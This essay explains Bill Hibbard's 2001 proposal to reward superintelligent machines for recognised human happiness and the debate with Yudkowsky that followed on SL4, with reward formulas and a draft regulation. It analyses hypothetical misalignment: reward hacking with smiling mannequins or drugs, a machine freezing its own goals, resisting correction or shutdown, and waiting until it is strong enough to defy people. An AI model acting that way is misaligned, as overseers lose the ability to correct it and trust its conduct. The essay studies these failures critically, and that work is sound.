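# Hibbard's proposal to reward machines for human happiness, and the molecular smiley faces objection

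## What Hibbard proposed in 2001

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed in 2001 that superintelligent machines, which would think far better than any person about nearly everything, should learn by being rewarded for human happiness. Such a machine would judge from faces, voices and body language whether people were happy, and would learn to repeat whatever had made them happy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, later replied that such a machine, once powerful enough, might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Their exchange, much of which took place on mailing lists, is a small and fairly concrete example of a large problem, because a designer can only reward what a machine can measure, and that is seldom quite what the designer wanted.

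Hibbard worked on visualisation at the university's Space Science and Engineering Center, where he wrote software, including Vis5D, that turns the output of weather models into moving three-dimensional pictures. He also ran a column called VisFiles in *Computer Graphics*, a periodical of SIGGRAPH, the computer-graphics group of the Association for Computing Machinery. When the inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil spoke about intelligent machines at the 2000 SIGGRAPH conference, the organisers asked him back the next day to continue, and Hibbard took this as permission to set visualisation aside for one issue. The resulting column, *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), set out in three pages a position that he was developing at book length. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a running list of his writings, Hibbard dates the column to February 2001 and calls it his first publication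 about intelligent machines, the one that "defines my basic position". The list also includes a September 2012 note titled "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column".

The book draft was already online, and by April 2001 Hibbard's *Götterdämmerung* (2001) had a section headed "Learning and Emotions Rather Than Laws", which summarizes his argument. Kluwer published the finished book the following year under the column's title, *Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard 2002). In it he went further, predicting that the most successful companies would be those whose chief executives in effect handed their decisions over to the machine. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, wrote that the column had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. This is misleading, because VisFiles was Hibbard's own regular slot, which he wrote himself or gave to guests until he signed off in *Goodbye* (Hibbard 2003). The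 reward proposal takes up about a paragraph of a 2,500-word summary for graphics programmers, so a reader should not expect the precision of a technical paper.

Hibbard thought Kurzweil was too optimistic in predicting intelligent machines in about thirty years, and guessed that they would arrive within a hundred. He expected them to develop in the servers of the internet. Because a network's value rises with the square of the number of people on it, he expected one machine or a handful to end up in close contact with everyone. A person can know perhaps 200 others well, and he thought a machine that knew billions well could manipulate society in ways that people could never follow. This was the threat he wanted to address.

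### Three ideas from machine learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system to behave in ways that earn more of a numerical reward. Suppose a program steers a toy car round a track, gaining one point for every metre of road and losing ten for every crash. At first it steers at random. The learning rule makes the program slightly more likely to repeat steering that came before a good score. After enough laps the car stays on the road, although nobody wrote instructions for taking a bend.

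In supervised learning, a system learns from labeled examples how to label new cases. For example, a program might start with ten thousand photographs of faces that people have marked "happy" or "unhappy". The program adjusts its internal numbers until its labels agree with the people's labels, and it can then label new photographs.

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the machine acts to make that number as high as it can. Suppose a delivery program gives 10 to a parcel that arrives whole and on time, 6 to one that arrives whole but late, and 0 to a broken one. On the fast road, the parcel has a one-in-five chance of breaking, so the expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The slow road is safe but always late, so its expected utility is 6, and the program takes the fast road.

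Reward and utility are easy to confuse, and the difference matters in this dispute. A reward is a signal that reaches the system while it acts, and training shapes its behaviour around that signal. A utility function ranks outcomes, including outcomes that have not happened yet. In 2001 Hibbard wrote only about reward, or "reinforcement", and he called the values that supply it "emotions". A reader objected to some of his vocabulary on SL4, a mailing list where people discussed superintelligence. Hibbard (2002), in *Re: New Singularity-relevant book*, explained that he was following Francis Crick and Gerald Edelman, for whom emotions are whatever reinforces or selects intelligent behaviour. So when he wrote that a machine should love people, he was describing where its reward comes from. He also expected such machines to be conscious, but the proposal does not depend on that.

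### The case against Asimov's laws

In 2001, the best-known scheme for safe robots came from fiction. In a 1942 story, Isaac Asimov gave his robots three ranked laws. A robot must not harm a human being or, by failing to act, allow one to be harmed. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two.

Hibbard argued that laws are always ambiguous, so someone has to judge how they apply. Under Asimov's laws, for example, a robot surgeon injures the patient by cutting but lets the patient come to harm by refusing to cut. Asimov amended his laws to deal with conflicts between people, but someone has to judge how the amendments apply too. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* (2002), Hibbard asked who that judge would be. Letting the machines judge their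 own cases would remove the safeguard, while human judges would be overwhelmed because a superintelligent machine faces problems too complicated for them to understand.

He supported this with the history of expert systems, which are programs made of hand-written if-then rules. Researchers had hoped that enough such rules would produce intelligence. The approach failed, in Hibbard's view because the world is too complicated for any fixed set of rules, and he saw no reason to expect rules to work better for producing good conduct. He argued that judgement is itself an intelligent behaviour, that intelligent behaviour has to be learned, and that learning needs something to reinforce it, so a designer who starts from laws still ends up needing values. When James Rogers objected on SL4 that programmers plainly can write intelligent behaviour by hand, Hibbard conceded that "cannot" was too absolute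 but maintained that the claim held for all practical purposes.

Hibbard also worried in the column about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in the laws that govern it. A very clever machine finds the gap between what a rule states and what its makers meant. This is a better argument against rules than the expert-system argument that they make a machine stupid, but it also applies to Hibbard's own proposal, because a reward signal can differ from what its makers meant in the same way. Hibbard did not ask in 2001 whether a machine might exploit that difference, which is more or less the question behind the smiley-face objection.

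### The design, step by step

In place of laws Hibbard wanted machines whose "primary, innate emotion is unconditional love for all humans". The engineering behind the phrase comes in this order:

1. Build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Hibbard named no training method, but supervised learning from labelled examples is the natural reading. The product is the recogniser.
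2. Hard-wire the recogniser into machines of much greater intelligence as their source of reward. Hibbard compared it in the 2002 paper to the innate human emotions for food, warmth and the avoidance of danger.
3. Let those machines learn their behaviour by reinforcement, with positive reward when people are happy and negative reward when they are unhappy.
4. Have the machines also learn to predict the future, as investors' programs already did with the prices of securities, and let predicted happiness serve as reward along with present happiness.
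5. If wanted, add predictions of measures of the quality of life, such as health and wealth.

Hibbard's proposal involves two learning machines of very unequal ability. The simple one learns to recognise happiness, and engineers then wire its recogniser into the more capable one, which chooses what to do. After that, the recogniser's standard for happiness stays fixed, however much the more capable machine learns about people. In the 2002 paper, Hibbard wrote that it "should not be difficult" for the simple machine to learn its task.

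Hibbard chose happiness for a political reason. Democracy is based on trusting people to be the best judges of their own interests, and a machine rewarded for their happiness would defer to them in the same way. The hard-wired part was only meant to be a starting point. Human teachers would raise the early machines, which would be good students because pleasing a teacher makes a human happy and so brings a reward. The machines would derive other emotions from their innate ones and learn from the teachers how to weigh one person's interests against another's. Hibbard added that the teachers should be sane people of good will.

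Hibbard's column lists facial expressions, voices and body language as signs of happiness, and then health and wealth. The 2002 paper widens the list to "other human behaviors". He never proposed that a machine should count smiles. A smile is one of many signs the recogniser would take in, and a fixed grin on someone with a flat voice and slumped shoulders ought to score badly. A fair objection is that everything on the list is a proxy, a measurable sign used in place of the thing that is wanted. Adding more signs makes the recogniser harder to fool, but it still doesn't measure how anybody feels.

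### The reward as a formula

Hibbard gave no formula in either the column or the 2002 paper. The one below is a reconstruction that mainly helps show which parts of his proposal he had settled and which he had left open.

Let $o_{i,t}$ stand for what the machine sees and hears of person $i$ at time $t$, and let $h$ be the hard-wired recogniser, which turns this into a score $s_{i,t}$ between −1 (plainly unhappy) and 1 (plainly happy). A rule $F$ combines the scores of all $N$ people into the reward $r_t$ for that moment. The value $V$ of a way of behaving, $\pi$, is the total reward that the machine predicts if it behaves in that way:

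$$s_{i,t} = h(o_{i,t}), \qquad r_t = F(s_{1,t}, \dots, s_{N,t}), \qquad V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r_t \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the machine's predicted possible futures, $T$ is how far ahead it looks, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count than earlier ones. Replacing $s_{i,t}$ with $h(o_{i,t}) + \lambda q_{i,t}$ adds health and wealth, where $q_{i,t}$ measures the person's quality of life and $\lambda$ is its weight. Happiness enters these formulas only through $h$.

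Hibbard was firmest about $F$. He warned against reducing a machine's values to one number, such as average happiness, since that might reinforce behaviour that kills unhappy people. For example, if two people score 0.8 and −0.6, the average is 0.1. If the unhappy person dies and is no longer counted, the average rises to 0.8. Adding the scores instead of averaging them has the same problem, because the total rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

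His model for something better was a mother's love for her children: she values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. To reflect the value she places on each child, the formula could keep counting people after they die, with a permanent score of −1. To reflect her attention to need, it could double every score below zero. The two people then total 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 while both are alive and 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 after the death, so killing no longer raises the total. Lifting the unhappy person from −0.6 to −0.4 gains 0.4, while the same lift for the cheerful one gains 0.2. Other rules would also work. Hibbard did not choose one, and the choice matters because it determines how much of one person's misery the machine will accept for the sake of other people's pleasure.

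A machine may also need a single number. Standard reinforcement learning compares courses of action by one total, so $F$ has to return one figure whatever goes into it. The wording of the column seems to rule this out, but Hibbard's objection was narrower elsewhere. The 2002 paper rejects a single number "representing the average human happiness", and *What is This Thing Called Love?*, a slide that summarizes the design in a few lines, has the same restriction. It seems safest to read him as objecting to the average rather than to any single number.

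### How acts reach distant rewards

The sum over time in the formula hides a difficulty that Hibbard thought about more than most of his critics did. Rewards often come long after the behaviour that earned them, with much other behaviour in between. A machine's advice on running schools might take twenty years to make anyone happier, and by then the machine will have given a great deal of other advice. Researchers call the problem of working out which behaviour deserves the reward the temporal credit assignment problem.

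Hibbard cited 1999 work by the neuroscientists Brown, Bullock and Grossberg, who had described a mechanism in animal brains that solves the problem when the delay is short and predictable. He proposed that simulation turns long delays into short ones. A model of the world can run through the twenty years in a moment, so the mechanism can link the imagined advice to the imagined result. People do this when they think through a chess game or a problem in their lives. He also proposed that consciousness is such a simulator, that it evolved for this purpose, and that a superintelligent machine would run one detailed enough to include the interactions of billions of people.

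The engineering idea is sound even without the theory of consciousness, because a learner with a good model of the world can test actions in the model before trying them on anyone. Hibbard overstated the need for such a model on SL4, where he wrote that any known effective solution for long and unpredictable delays requires a simulation of the world. Methods that pass credit backwards one step at a time without a world model already existed, though long delays make them slow.

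In Hibbard's proposal, the simulator lets the machine consider more than the next smile. He expected the machine to balance immediate gratification against people's best long-term happiness, much as people do for themselves. However, the simulated future still has to be scored, and the only scorer in the design is the recogniser, or a prediction of what the recogniser would report. Simulating further ahead applies the recogniser to more of the future without making it any better at judging happiness.

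### No interests of its own

The remaining cautions in the column are about the machine's attitude to itself. Love ordinarily includes wanting to be with the person one loves, and Hibbard warned that a machine built to want this might impose itself on people who want to be alone. He suggested rewarding the machine when people want its company, so that it would try to be attractive to them and would not force itself on them.

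More generally, Hibbard thought it very dangerous to give a machine any values in its own interest, because people would not understand its thoughts and so could never tell what it was doing for them from what it was doing for itself. By 2002 he had recognized that a machine that serves people will still come to value some things about itself, such as the accuracy of its simulations. He judged these interests safe because they derive from human interests and so stay subordinate to them. But that doesn't make them safe, because a machine might resist being switched off purely because it predicts that people will be less happy without it.

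Hibbard accepted that a machine with no stake in its own welfare would need someone else to look after it, and he wanted people to take responsibility for their machines' happiness. He read Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* as a story about a maker who abandons what he has made. He hoped that keeping the machines happy would be easy, because the Dalai Lama teaches that happiness comes from compassion and lack of ego, which are roughly the traits the machines would be designed to have.

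Hibbard did not expect his proposal to be adopted voluntarily. He thought corporations would prefer machines that maximise profit, armies would prefer machines that win wars, and companies would argue hard for the right to build what they liked. Bill Joy, a computer scientist, had recently called for a ban on intelligent machines, but Hibbard thought he had no chance of getting one because voters would not turn down wealth without work. He thought they might support regulation like the rules for cars and household chemicals. It would have to come before the first disaster, since superintelligent machines could dominate any later debate about their own regulation. Although Hibbard had no faith in laws for machines to follow, he wanted a law requiring manufacturers to ensure that every intelligent machine loved all humans and had no values in its own interest.

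## The first objections and the revised design, 2002 to 2005

Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "The singularity" meant a time when machine intelligence would rise very quickly to very high levels, and the institute wanted the machines that reached those levels to be benevolent, or "Friendly". Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described a design for a machine that would reason about its goals and improve them as it came to understand people, whereas Hibbard's machine would learn whatever behaviour brought it reward.

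The two men argued mostly on SL4, an open mailing list where many others joined in. Hibbard thought most members wanted AI to develop without regulation, so he was arguing in front of an unsympathetic audience.

### Would the machine keep its own reward system?

In December 2002 Hibbard told the list that the key to human safety was to control the values that reinforce a machine's learning. Yudkowsky answered that a simple system of this kind "would almost instantly short out" once it could modify itself, because it would delete the parts that deliver the reinforcement. Hibbard thought Yudkowsky must have a crude form of reinforcement learning in mind. He held that a robust form would include a simulation of the world, and that planning and reasoning about goals emerge from that simulation.

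Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had assumed a simulation all along and did not see how it changed anything. He argued that the machine contains modules that alter its goals in response to events, such as a person's smile, but that it always judges possible futures by its current goals. Once it can rewrite its own program, it can also consider removing those modules. If it keeps them, its goals will shift and it will work towards the new ones, leaving the world further from what it aims at now. It therefore removes them and, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "flash-freezes itself".

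Suppose a machine spends its first month among sociable people and comes to aim at filling the world with parties. More reinforcement would teach it that many people like to be left alone. But the machine judges that lesson by its present goal, and learning it would only lead to fewer parties, so the machine deletes the module that would have taught it. A more accurate simulation doesn't help, since it only shows the machine more clearly that the lesson would reduce the number of parties.

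The argument works for a machine whose goals are patterns formed by past rewards. A machine that instead evaluated each future by the reward it predicted there would have a reason to keep learning, because learning how to please people brings more reward. Hibbard did not make this defence, which would have been better than the simulation alone. But such a machine may be able to get reward more easily by interfering with its source than by pleasing people.

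Yudkowsky also asked what would happen if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted, and how the design would recover from its programmers' philosophical errors. His best guess was that good consists in people getting what they want, however they define it, but he thought this might also be wrong. He suggested that people can recover from such errors because they treat a moral argument as evidence about something outside themselves. Someone who realises he has been cruel does not usually wish he had stayed ignorant. The 2001 design had no comparable way to recover, so if the programmers picked the wrong thing for the recogniser to recognise, the machine would go on pursuing it.

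### Bad intentions or bad definitions

In May 2003, Hibbard criticized the institute's own recommendations in turn, in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003). His main objection was political, that the guidelines left out the regulation he thought necessary to restrain corporations and governments. He also objected that they used words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" without defining them, which would let a rich company define them to suit itself. He argued that only a machine that already knew most people intimately could apply the institute's definition of friendliness, and asked what would guide the machine until then. He also thought that Bayesian reasoning, the updating of beliefs by the laws of probability, could not produce intelligence without learning from experience.

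Yudkowsky conceded the next day that his theory was incomplete. He wrote that a finished theory would have to refer only to things that physically exist, information that reaches the machine's senses, and computations the machine knows how to perform. He conceded almost nothing on politics, arguing that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the danger is someone doing it by accident. A company that set out to build a superintelligent profit-maker would not get rich, he argued, because the machine "would not hear what they thought they had said". In his view, people who fought over which values to give it were fighting over who got to commit suicide.

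Hibbard feared that selfish people would get what they asked for from their machines, while Yudkowsky feared that builders would get something other than what they asked for. Both fears can be justified at once, but they lead to different policies. If good values are easy to state and selfish people will avoid stating them, the law should prescribe them. But if nobody yet knows how to state them, such a law would make every builder repeat the same mistake.

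Hibbard thought the statement could start out crude. On 11 May, he wrote that babies love their mothers because of simple values about touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds. As a baby learns more about its mother, it connects those simple values to a rich set of values about her. In the same way, a machine that began with simple measures of happiness would build up a model of what makes people happy over the long run, and its values would change as human values changed. This partly answers Yudkowsky's question about philosophical errors, but only for errors that people notice themselves, and only if noticing them changes what makes people look happy.

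Durant Schoon, another member of the list, asked why this growth would happen, and why it would go in the right direction. He suggested that a machine that followed its rule literally might invade everyone with "nano-serotonin-reuptake-inhibiting-bliss-bots", tiny robots that adjust brain chemistry. Hibbard answered that brain chemicals bring short-term but not long-term happiness, and that an intelligent machine would learn this. He also said that calling one direction right is a value judgement, and that a machine can judge values only by values it already has. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes that a machine will reason its way to goodness from nothing. It also makes Hibbard's own starting values more important, because everything the machine later values has to grow out of them.

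### The draft regulation

On 26 May Yudkowsky issued a challenge to name one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe singularity. He said that no one who wanted AI regulation had been able to do so. Hibbard accepted the challenge three days later, while admitting that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement.

His draft covers any artifact that learns (its responses to inputs change over time) and can perform at least $N$ mathematical operations a second. Such an artifact must have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value. An algorithm that recognises happiness in facial expressions, voices and body language must supply that value, and experts in human behaviour must train the algorithm by supervised learning. This more or less restates the 2001 recogniser as a legal requirement and adds the training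 method that the column had left out.

Hibbard guessed $N$ at $10^{15}$. He wanted a number high enough not to affect ordinary computing and low enough to exclude machines much more intelligent than people. For comparison, he cited a supercomputer centre that ran at $4 \times 10^{13}$ operations a second, a twenty-fifth of the threshold. Most weather models do not learn, so the rule would not apply to them at any speed, and exemptions would be available on application for other harmless programs.

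He sketched two ways to enforce it. Under the strict one, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could build learning machines above the threshold. Every chip faster than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of $N$ would contain a mechanism to detect when it had been joined to a large cluster working on one problem. The chip would then stop unless it had an inspection certificate. Police would look for informers among the designers, since an ambitious project needs many people and people quarrel. The looser version would also license private projects, but inspectors would join the design teams and the designers would have to prove that they complied. Hibbard knew that the scheme might fail. For instance, new hardware could make enormous computing power cheap, or somebody could reach human-level intelligence with only $10^{11}$ operations a second.

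### The drug and the mannequins

Yudkowsky replied in less than two hours. On democracy, he wrote that Congress is dangerous because it cannot understand how little it knows, and he offered the draft as an example of the fatal mistakes that would result. He found the mistake in the clause about faces, voices and body language.

As Hibbard quotes the message, a drug that Yudkowsky called "euphoride" would satisfy the clause, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would appear to work until it could physically replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it could win the resulting battle.

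In the drug case, the people are real and the recogniser may be right about them, since they are happy at that moment. The problem is the choice of pleasure as the value to reward. Most people want more from life than to feel pleasure, and training the recogniser on better examples of pleasure would not change that.

The mannequin case doesn't require any real people. Each figure only needs a face, a voice and a posture that the recogniser scores as happy, and small figures take little material. If each mannequin weighed a millionth of a gram, a quintillion ($10^{18}$) of them would weigh a million tonnes, and there would be about 160 million for every person alive in 2003. If the machine added up the scores, real people would contribute almost nothing to the total. Averaging doesn't help much. If real people average 0.3 on a scale that ends at 1, and every mannequin scores 1, the overall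 average is within a hundred-millionth of 1. Starving all the real people would barely change it. Yudkowsky made the same objection three years later, using smiley faces as his example.

The claim about weakness was the most damaging one for a regulator, because inspectors can only test a machine while it is still weak. It might pass because it cannot yet make mannequins, so pleasing real people is its best route to reward. It might also pass because it foresees that people would fight back, and is waiting until it is stronger. A better simulation of the world makes waiting more likely, so the feature Hibbard relied on for safety also makes good behaviour weaker evidence of safety.

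Hibbard replied the next day but did not address this point. He argued that Yudkowsky had described a tight stimulus-response loop, which has nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent machine, he wrote, would develop a model of the world that equates human happiness with a loving family life, food and shelter, freedom, friends and a meaningful vocation, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He repeated the comparison with a baby and added an example from his own marriage. He loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, which is a simple value, but it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

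Hibbard would no doubt reject a tape recording of his wife's happy voice, but that is odd evidence for his design. He rejects the recording because he cares about his wife, and the sound matters to him as a sign of how she is. A machine with a good model of the world would also know the difference between a wife and a recording, but it would act on that knowledge only if its reward depended on the difference. The draft regulation made the reward depend on faces, voices and body language. In Hibbard's favor, people do begin with an infant's crude rewards, and most of them grow up to love other people rather than smiles. Yudkowsky had argued in December that this development relies on a great deal of inborn structure, which evolved under pressures that no machine has faced, and that a designer would have to transfer this structure deliberately. Hibbard expected the same development to come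 with intelligence, but he gave no mechanism that would lead a machine to love people rather than the signs of their happiness.

Hibbard made a stronger point when he said that the argument could "be applied against any grounded" definition of values, meaning any definition tied to something that a machine can sense. This is true, because a sufficiently capable machine can fake whatever it senses. Hibbard took this as a reason to distrust the argument. He thought that the institute had avoided the problem only by leaving its supergoal, the goal from which all the others follow, so vague that anyone could read anything into it. This criticism is partly fair, because Yudkowsky himself had said that a finished theory must refer to sensory information and known computations, so he would have to solve the same problem. But the objection still applied to Hibbard's own definition, which he wanted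 to write into law.

Yudkowsky had also said that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would ban Hibbard's architecture, which he called "invariably fatal". Hibbard replied that a ban on reinforcement learning would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence.

### A recogniser that keeps learning

A year later, in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, Hibbard (2004) replaced the hard-wired recogniser with one that never stops learning. He presented the three-page paper that October in Arlington, Virginia, at a symposium of the AAAI, then the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.

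The paper describes a brain as a set of learning processes, each with its own reward, that use one another's outputs. For example, one process may be rewarded for predicting what the eyes will see next, and another may use the resulting model of the world to look for food. Hibbard applied the same scheme to safety. He wrote that supervised learning could produce a fixed ability to recognise people and their happiness, but that it would be safer to keep this ability up to date because the world changes, especially under the influence of intelligent machines.

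In the two-process design, one set of processes learns to recognise humans and whether they are happy. Its reward is agreement from the humans it currently recognises. Another set learns how to act in the world. Its reward is human happiness, judged by whatever criteria the recogniser has learned so far. Hibbard gave no formula, but the design is easy enough to write down. Let $h_t$ be the recogniser as it stands at time $t$, and let $H_t$ be the set of things that it then counts as human. Let $A_{i,t}$ be 1 if member $i$ of that set agrees with the recogniser's latest judgements, and 0 if not. With $o_{i,t}$ again standing for what the machine sees and hears of $i$, and $F$ for the rule that combines the scores:

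$$a_t = \frac{1}{|H_t|}\sum_{i \in H_t} A_{i,t}, \qquad r_t = F\big(\{\,h_t(o_{i,t}) : i \in H_t\,\}\big)$$

The recogniser learns to raise $a_t$, and the process that acts learns to raise $r_t$. The 2001 design had no $a_t$, and its $h$ had no time subscript.

Suppose the recogniser classifies a shop-window mannequin as a happy woman. People tell it this is wrong, so its agreement with them falls and it changes its criteria. A hard-wired recogniser would repeat the mistake forever. But the correction works only if people see the first mannequin and object before the machine has made vast numbers of them.

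The design is also circular, because the recogniser determines who counts as human, and those counted as human judge whether the recogniser is right. If it recognised 100 people and then wrongly admitted 900 talking dolls that approve of everything, agreement would stand at 90 per cent even if every person objected. The dolls could then approve the admission of more dolls. The design therefore depends heavily on the initial set of humans and on the recogniser never making a large mistake all at once, and the paper covers neither.

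Hibbard (2005), *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, addressed the mannequin objection in print, describing it as a claim from online discussions that his machines would make huge numbers of "smiling dolls". He called the claim absurd because it assumed that people would be better than superintelligent machines at recognising humans and their happiness. He added that the machines must constantly relearn their classifications, as people do, particularly once technology can alter human bodies. The relearning requirement is a substantive addition, but the appeal to superior recognition has the same weakness as the tape-recording example, because a machine can be excellent at recognising people without its reward depending on that skill.

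### Happiness over a lifetime

Hibbard's 2004 and 2005 papers both try to address the problem of machines using a drug to make people happy. In 2004 he wanted powerful machines to give heavy weight to long-term happiness, so that they would not provide immediate pleasure that led to misery later. In 2005 he also changed the target to "long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure". He drew on the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who held that people find happiness through a purpose outside their own pleasure rather than by chasing pleasure.

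Suppose a drug gives a score of 1 this year and −0.5 in each of the next twenty, while an ordinary life scores 0.2 every year. If each year counts half as much as the one before, the drug totals 0.5 and the ordinary life 0.4, so the machine hands out the drug. If each year counts 95 per cent as much as the one before, the drug totals about −5.1 and the ordinary life about 2.6.

However, this depends on the drug causing a hangover. A perfect drug that gave a score of 1 every year would win at any weighting. Robin Lee Powell raised this problem on SL4 in June 2006, suggesting that a machine might simply leave people's pleasure centres switched on. Hibbard replied that most people would not recognise someone in that state as satisfied with life, because they look for activity, love, meaningful work and curious conversation, and that the machine would recognise this too. He counted what people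 say, and the whole way they live, as expressions of happiness. This is a much better target than a smile, but it requires the recogniser to be right about nearly everything people care about.

### The dead and the worst-off

Rewarding a machine for average happiness would reward it for killing unhappy people. The 2001 column had no remedy for this danger, but the 2004 paper proposed continuing to count people after their deaths, at the lowest possible happiness. If three people score 8, 6 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, their average is 5. Killing the third person raises the average to $(8+6)/2 = 7$ if she is no longer counted, but lowers it to $(8+6+0)/3 \approx 4.67$ if she is counted at 0.

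The rule gives the dead the lowest score, so it protects people only to the extent that they score above that while alive. If the lowest score is 0, someone who already scores 0 and has no prospect of improvement can die without changing the average, and the machine might save effort by letting them die. The rule also affects births if the machine adds up scores on a scale from −1 to 1 and counts distant years as fully as near ones. A person who scores 0.6 for eighty years adds 48 to the total. After death she counts as −1 a year, so after 48 years she has cancelled her contribution, and from then on her net contribution is negative. Unless the machine could abolish death, it would have a reason to prevent people from being born.

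Hibbard also wanted unhappiness to weigh much more heavily than happiness. In 2005 he went further and borrowed a principle from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people who did not know their own place in society would choose to make the worst-off as well off as possible. Suppose the machine can change the happiness scores of three people from 8, 6 and 1 to either 10, 9 and 1 or 7, 5 and 3. The first outcome has the higher average, 6.67 against 5, but the second is better under Rawls's principle because the least happy person rises from 1 to 3. Hibbard liked the principle because it stops a majority from getting its way by oppressing a minority.

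Under the two rules together, a machine that looked only at the lowest score would have no reason to help anyone once somebody had died, because the lowest score would be 0 and nothing the machine did could raise it. Hibbard saw the same problem with people whose illness makes them inconsolably unhappy. He wrote that they could distort the principle until machines failed to serve everybody else and that "this should be avoided", but he did not say how. He hoped that a superintelligence would be able to console anyone. A simple fix is to compare the next-lowest scores whenever the lowest are equal, and so on up the list. Hibbard regarded such details as political questions for the public to settle.

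The machine also needs reward for accurate predictions in order to learn its simulation of the world, and that reward might lead it to take resources from people to build more computers. Hibbard would let it expand only when it predicted that the extra accuracy would produce a net gain in human happiness. This is sensible, but the machine applies the limit using its own estimate of happiness, so the limit is no more reliable than the recogniser.

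### Counterfeit agreement

Yudkowsky turned to the two-process design in June 2006, during a quarrel about how he had presented the 2001 column. He thought it had a similar problem to the hard-wired design, which a fake smile could satisfy. "Tiny molecular speakers" chirping their approval of the machine's judgements, he wrote, could satisfy the new one. Hibbard replied that people depend on agreeing with one another about classifications and mostly manage it. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn the human consensus if it was rewarded for agreeing with humans about classifications, and that hardly anyone disagrees about what a human is.

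Everything depends on that "if", because a designer can reward only the signs of agreement that reach the machine, such as a spoken yes or a pressed button. In the formula, $A_{i,t}$ is one more measurement, and a loudspeaker can imitate agreement just as a mannequin can imitate a smile.

Yudkowsky's version is slightly oversimplified, though. The part of the machine that is rewarded for agreement only classifies things, so it cannot build speakers. The part that acts on the world is rewarded only for human happiness, and Hibbard had insisted in 2004 that nothing else should reinforce outward behaviour, so the machine is not directly rewarded for collecting approval.

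It may have an indirect one. The process that acts has to judge future events, and by then the recogniser will have changed. Hibbard did not say which version it should use. Leaving out the separate people for simplicity, and writing $k$ for the number of steps ahead, the choice is between

$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} \gamma^{k} F\big(h_t(o_{t+k})\big)\right] \quad\text{and}\quad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} \gamma^{k} F\big(h_{t+k}(o_{t+k})\big)\right]$$

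Under $V_{\text{now}}$ the machine judges the future by today's recogniser, $h_t$. Any later correction would lead it to do things that score worse by today's standard, so it has a reason to stop the recogniser from learning. Yudkowsky's argument of December 2002 fits this version of the design well. Under $V_{\text{later}}$ the machine judges each future event by the recogniser of that time, $h_{t+k}$. It has no reason to resist corrections, but it gains if they make the recogniser report happiness more readily. A crowd of speakers that vote to count mannequins as happy people would do that very well. Changing the people themselves until they are easily satisfied might also do it, a possibility that Hibbard took up years later.

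Hibbard had written in May 2003, as a general reassurance, that a machine with humans "in its loop" would have no motive to design a successor without them. Under $V_{\text{later}}$, however, the machine's motive is to keep something in the loop that the recogniser accepts as human, which need not be a living person.

Continued learning answers much of the original objection. It corrects accidental mistakes, and it lets the recogniser follow people as they change, which the 2001 design could not do. Both benefits require people's corrections to reach the recogniser by a route that the acting part of the machine cannot influence, or has no reason to. This is fairly easy to arrange for a laboratory program, but much harder for the machine Hibbard expected, which would know billions of people well and advise them on most of what they do.

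## The smiley-face passage and the quarrel of June 2006

On 4 June 2006 Yudkowsky posted drafts of two book chapters to SL4 and asked readers to report gross mistakes while he could still correct them. One of the chapters, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), was an introduction to Friendly AI that he intended as a replacement for *Creating Friendly AI*. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) published it in their collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. A few pages of the chapter concern Hibbard. He objected to them the day after the draft appeared, and the two men argued about them until the middle of the month.

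### The passage

Yudkowsky divides failed attempts at Friendly AI into philosophical and technical failures, and admits that the border between them is thin. A philosophical failure means building the wrong thing, so that even success would help nobody. His example is a programmer who builds a machine to bring about communism, sincerely expecting it to make people happier. In a technical failure, the code does not do what its builders think it does, and his example is Hibbard's proposal.

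Hibbard's proposal could have served as an example of either philosophical or technical failure. In 2003 Yudkowsky had raised both the happiness drug, a philosophical failure, and the mannequins, a technical one. The passage leaves out the drug and covers only whether Hibbard's machine would pursue human happiness, not whether happiness is the right thing to pursue.

The smiley-face passage opens by quoting most of the paragraph in which Hibbard set out the reward proposal in his 2001 column. The quotation leaves out the next sentence, on health and wealth, and his later warning against rewarding average happiness. These omissions make the proposal look a little cruder than it was, but the objection would still apply if the sentences were included, because a machine can fake measurements of health too.

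Yudkowsky then tells a story about the US Army, which wanted a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting many numerical connections) to spot camouflaged tanks. The researchers had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it classified every photograph in the other half correctly. The Pentagon ran its own tests and found that the network did no better than chance. The network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones, because the researchers' photographs showed the tanks under cloudy skies and the empty forest in sunshine.

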